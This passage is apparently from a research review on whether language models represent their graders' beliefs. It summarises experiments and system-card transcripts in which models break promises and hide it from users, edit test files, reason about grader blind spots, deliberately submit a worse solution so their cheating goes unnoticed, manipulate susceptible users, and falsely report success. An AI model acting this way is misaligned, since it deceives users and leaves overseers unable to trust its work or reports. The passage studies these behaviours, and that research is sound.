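The early checkpoint's odds of breaking its promise were about twice as high under the first belief as under the second, and the late checkpoint's odds were about 68 times as high.

After reading that the grader rewards finishing, the late checkpoint broke its promises 87% of the time, close to its rate before it read any of the documents. After reading that the grader rewards honesty, it almost stopped breaking them. This fits a model that already assumed its grader wanted the task finished. Both sets of documents lowered the early checkpoint's rate well below its starting level. The researchers suspect that the documents brought honesty to mind regardless of who they said wanted it.

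Some of the documents described situations much like this test, so the model did not have to generalize far. But in a second test, where the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified a report to a regulator, the late checkpoint's honesty again depended much more on its belief about the grader than the early checkpoint's did.

In one transcript, which the researchers chose as an illustration, the late checkpoint restated that the leadership counted any broken commitment as a failure. It then wrote: "The grader runs unit tests; they will fail; so the grader would mark fail." It made the promise, used the tool and did not tell the user, and in its reasoning it called this explicit deception.

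In this scenario, the grader runs tests and has no beliefs about the promise, but the model gets administrator rights only because the supervisor believes the promise is sincere. The model could predict that the promise will work by representing that belief, or by using a rule that promising leads to rights. The experiment doesn't show which the model did, because it changes what the grader rewards but not how much the supervisor trusts the model. If the documents had described supervisors who have learned that AI models break such promises, a model that tracks the supervisor's beliefs would have had reason to try something else.

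### Models trained to please or to cheat

A gap is informative only if the method can identify which party a model serves. To check this, the researchers trained one version of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to please the grader, another to please the users and a third to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the gaps always favoured the party each version had learned to please. For instance, when the grader and users disagreed about comprehensions, the version trained to please the grader showed a gap of 81 points.

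The version trained to please users did less well, siding slightly with the grader against users on average across the other three sets of tasks. The researchers attribute this more to the version than to the method, because the original model already leaned towards the grader and this training had the least effect. They may be right, but they tested the method on models whose loyalties they had tried to instil, so a failed test can mean that either the training or the measurement went wrong.

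Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, supplied two models for a more independent check. It had trained gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 on programming tasks with unit tests, and both had learned to edit the test files instead of solving the problems. The gap for comprehensions on short Python problems, averaged over the three parties opposed to the grader, was as follows.

| | Original model | Model trained to exploit tests |
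|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

Redwood's staff already had the impression that gpt-oss-120b had learned to exploit tests more thoroughly than Kimi K2.5, which is consistent with the measurement. The documents never mentioned editing test files, so gpt-oss-120b's sensitivity to invented preferences about loops suggests that it had learned something more general than how to edit test files.

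The evidence for Kimi K2.5 is weaker. Against users alone, its gap rose only from 0 to 7 points. The researchers normally finetuned one model for each setting. When they repeated one setting five times on a smaller model with an earlier recipe, the final share of programs with comprehensions ranged from 82% to 86%. They think the true spread is larger, because the five sets of documents largely overlapped. Each gap is the difference between two such shares, so variation between runs could account for much of the 7 points.

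A model can also exploit its tests without any such sensitivity. Højmark and colleagues give the example of a model that always adds an instruction to skip difficult tests. It could do this from a narrow habit, without reasoning about reward. Conversely, a model that seeks reward can behave well as long as it believes good behaviour earns the reward.

For the same reason, the type of exploit doesn't reliably show what a policy represents. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* sorts exploits by what they act on, from surface features such as length to the evaluator's environment. The last group includes both rewriting tests and camera-angle tricks like the robot hand's, which needed only a feature-to-approval map.

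### Grader awareness in Anthropic's models

Anthropic has looked for signs that its models think about graders unprompted. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 includes examples from early in the model's training. In one, the model had to add a post to a business's scheduling tool. Nobody had mentioned grading, but the model wrote a list of what "the grader" probably checked, such as the presence of a discount code and the absence of hashtags.

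Another example is closer in structure to a false-belief task. The model had to schedule a lesson to go live on a date that had already passed according to its own computer's clock. It speculated that the clock in the grader's environment might show an earlier date, so it was keeping the grader's information separate from its own. But a grading program's clock is a setting, so the model could have reasoned this way by representing only the grader's inputs, without representing any beliefs.

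Another transcript comes from Anthropic's test of dangerous capabilities in a version of the model without the usual training to refuse harmful requests. The task involved a trade-off between two requirements, and the model favoured the one the grader could check, reasoning that an offline grader probably couldn't verify the other. This is explicit reasoning about a blind spot, and it too concerns what the grader can check.

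Anthropic writes that the early examples imply that the model prioritized appearing to succeed over succeeding. It saw no clear instances of such open reasoning in the final model, which also made fewer misleading claims about its work than earlier models did.

Anthropic sampled tens of thousands of episodes from its reinforcement learning to look for grader awareness that the model never put into words. It recorded the model's activations at fifty random points in each episode and used a natural language autoencoder to translate them into short descriptions. A second model judged whether each description reflected thoughts about a grader or a marking scheme. In about 5% of the episodes, the second model found such awareness even though neither the prompt nor the first model's output mentioned grading. Awareness that looked exploitative appeared in 0.5% of all sampled episodes, including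 some whose prompts did mention grading.

Anthropic calls these results preliminary and doesn't trust them as precise rates. It thinks 5% may be too low, because fifty points cover only a small part of a long episode. Errors could also make it too high. Suppose one flagged description is enough to mark an episode, and the judging model wrongly flags one description in 1,000, independently of the others. It would then mark 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or 4.9%, of episodes even if the trained model never thought about graders. Anthropic says other early experiments give it some confidence that the signal is real.

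Awareness of a grader also need not affect behaviour. Anthropic tested whether it did in a later model, Claude Fable 5, by suppressing an internal representation of the grader. According to Højmark and colleagues' summary, the model's training reward fell and its behaviour changed, mostly in habits of style and presentation that graders encourage. The model therefore used its representation of the grader, but this could be as simple as "someone will grade this", perhaps with some expectation of what earns a high mark.

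### Steering towards an automated grader

In September 2026, the forum post *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment* reported an experiment on a related contrast, between human and automated evaluators. The researchers wrote 270 pairs of prompts for Qwen3.6-27B. One prompt in each pair stated that a script would verify the answer, and the other that a human would evaluate it. They computed the difference in the model's activations between the two prompts and averaged it over all pairs. To steer the model towards automated grading, they added this average, called a *steering vector*, to the activations at one layer while the model worked on other tasks. They subtracted it to steer towards a human evaluator.

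Steering towards automated grading made the model more likely to let a person die in one fictional scenario and to leak company secrets in another. On a test of common misconceptions, it more often gave answers it could identify as false, sometimes reasoning that the popular mistake would be marked correct on a trivia test. When the researchers steered towards a human, the model was more likely to give a better answer even if it meant a lower score.

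Other results went the opposite way. On one set of programming tasks with impossible tests, the model cheated more when steered towards a human evaluator, and often explained at length why it had cheated. It also tended to flatter users more. In a text-based adventure game, steering towards automated grading led to more killing but less deception and manipulation.

That last result is the most relevant to belief models. One reply in the discussion suggests that an automated grader, unlike a person, can't be deceived, which might explain why a model deceives less when it expects automated grading. However, the model deceived characters in the game's story, and lying to them would not help it mislead its evaluator.

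The researchers say they trust their measurements but aren't sure how to interpret them. The vector may carry information about which behaviour will earn reward. They doubt that this fully explains the results, because it is hard to see why an automated grader would reward a killing. They think it more likely that training has given the model different characters for different settings, one of which treats tasks as games to exploit. In the discussion, one of them guessed that the effects come almost entirely from a collection of learned habits and noted that Qwen seldom reasons about "the grader". If so, a feature-to-approval map would be enough, provided its features included signs of automated grading.

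A reader pointed out that the prompts changed the evaluator and the standard together, since the scripts checked for correctness while the humans judged overall quality. The reader repeated the experiment on a smaller scale with all four combinations of evaluator and standard, which made it possible to steer along each difference separately.

At low strength, the vector for the evaluator left the rate of killing at 72% in both directions. With the vector for the standard, the rate was 56% when steering towards overall quality and 78% when steering towards correctness. On tasks with a flawed marking scheme, the vector for the evaluator had the larger effect. It raised a measure of how far the model favoured the scheme over good answers from 12 to 23, while the vector for the standard lowered it from 18 to 15.

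The reader described this work as rushed. At a higher strength, even a random vector moved the rates in the two fictional scenarios by as much as 46 points between one direction and the other, so only the low-strength results for those scenarios deserve much weight. The design is still useful because it separates who grades an answer from what earns a good grade, but it doesn't vary what the evaluator knows.

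### Earlier evidence with people and simulated users

The experiments above mostly involve automated graders. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a 2024 study by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, tested how training a model affects people's ability to judge its answers. Raters had a few minutes to decide whether each answer was correct. After reinforcement learning from human feedback, the models were no better at the tasks, but raters accepted wrong answers more often, by about 24 percentage points for questions about long passages and 18 for programming problems. The trained models supported wrong answers with invented or selectively chosen evidence, and wrote faulty programs that passed the raters' own tests and were harder to read.

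This is a clear case of training that exploits people's false beliefs, but selection for plausible evidence could produce it without the language model representing those beliefs. To test whether the model represented them, the researchers would have had to tell it that some raters had more time or had already seen the solution, then check whether it adapted its answers.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a language model on approval from simulated users and found that it did adapt to individuals. In one experiment, only 2% of the users were open to manipulation, and the model learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving properly with everybody else. In another setting, it learned to claim that a booking had succeeded when it had failed.

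The model could have learned to single out susceptible users without representing their beliefs, by connecting signs of susceptibility in their messages with the reward that manipulation then earned. A feature-to-approval map with one extra cue would be enough. The model could also have done it by representing what each type of user rewards, or what each type is likely to believe. The false claims about bookings work only if the user doesn't know the truth, but a model that had learned only that reports of success earn approval would make them too.

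### Varying what the evaluator knows

Most of the experiments described here change what the evaluator rewards or who the evaluator is, or observe that the model thinks about the evaluator. None of them changes only what the evaluator knows. If the evaluator is a test script, it has no beliefs for a model to represent.

The example that comes closest to a belief model is from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos, as quoted by Højmark and colleagues. A model that had obtained the correct answers to a task without permission deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". If it had followed a rule that higher scores are better, it would have submitted the perfect solution. Instead, it tried to keep someone from correctly concluding that it had cheated, which takes the same kind of belief model as causing a false belief. But this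 is a single transcript with a stated reason, and a model can also learn from human writing that cheats avoid perfect scores.

Contrastive documents could test this systematically, since Højmark and colleagues expect their method to work for dispositions other than reward-seeking. In the task with the broken promise, two copies of a model could learn that human raters reward honesty and read only the final report. One copy would also learn that an engineer tells the raters beforehand which tools the model used. The raters' standard and what they see of the model's work would be the same for both copies, so any difference in how often the copies admit to using the forbidden tool would have to come from the engineer's message. As a control, a third copy would learn that the engineer gives this information to an archivist who grades nothing.

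If the documents never mentioned how informed raters mark a denial, the model would have to infer this from what the raters know. But a negative result would be hard to interpret. Højmark and colleagues found that models could often state the invented facts when asked but failed to recall them during a task. *SimpleToM*, which used stories, found the same gap between knowing something and using it.
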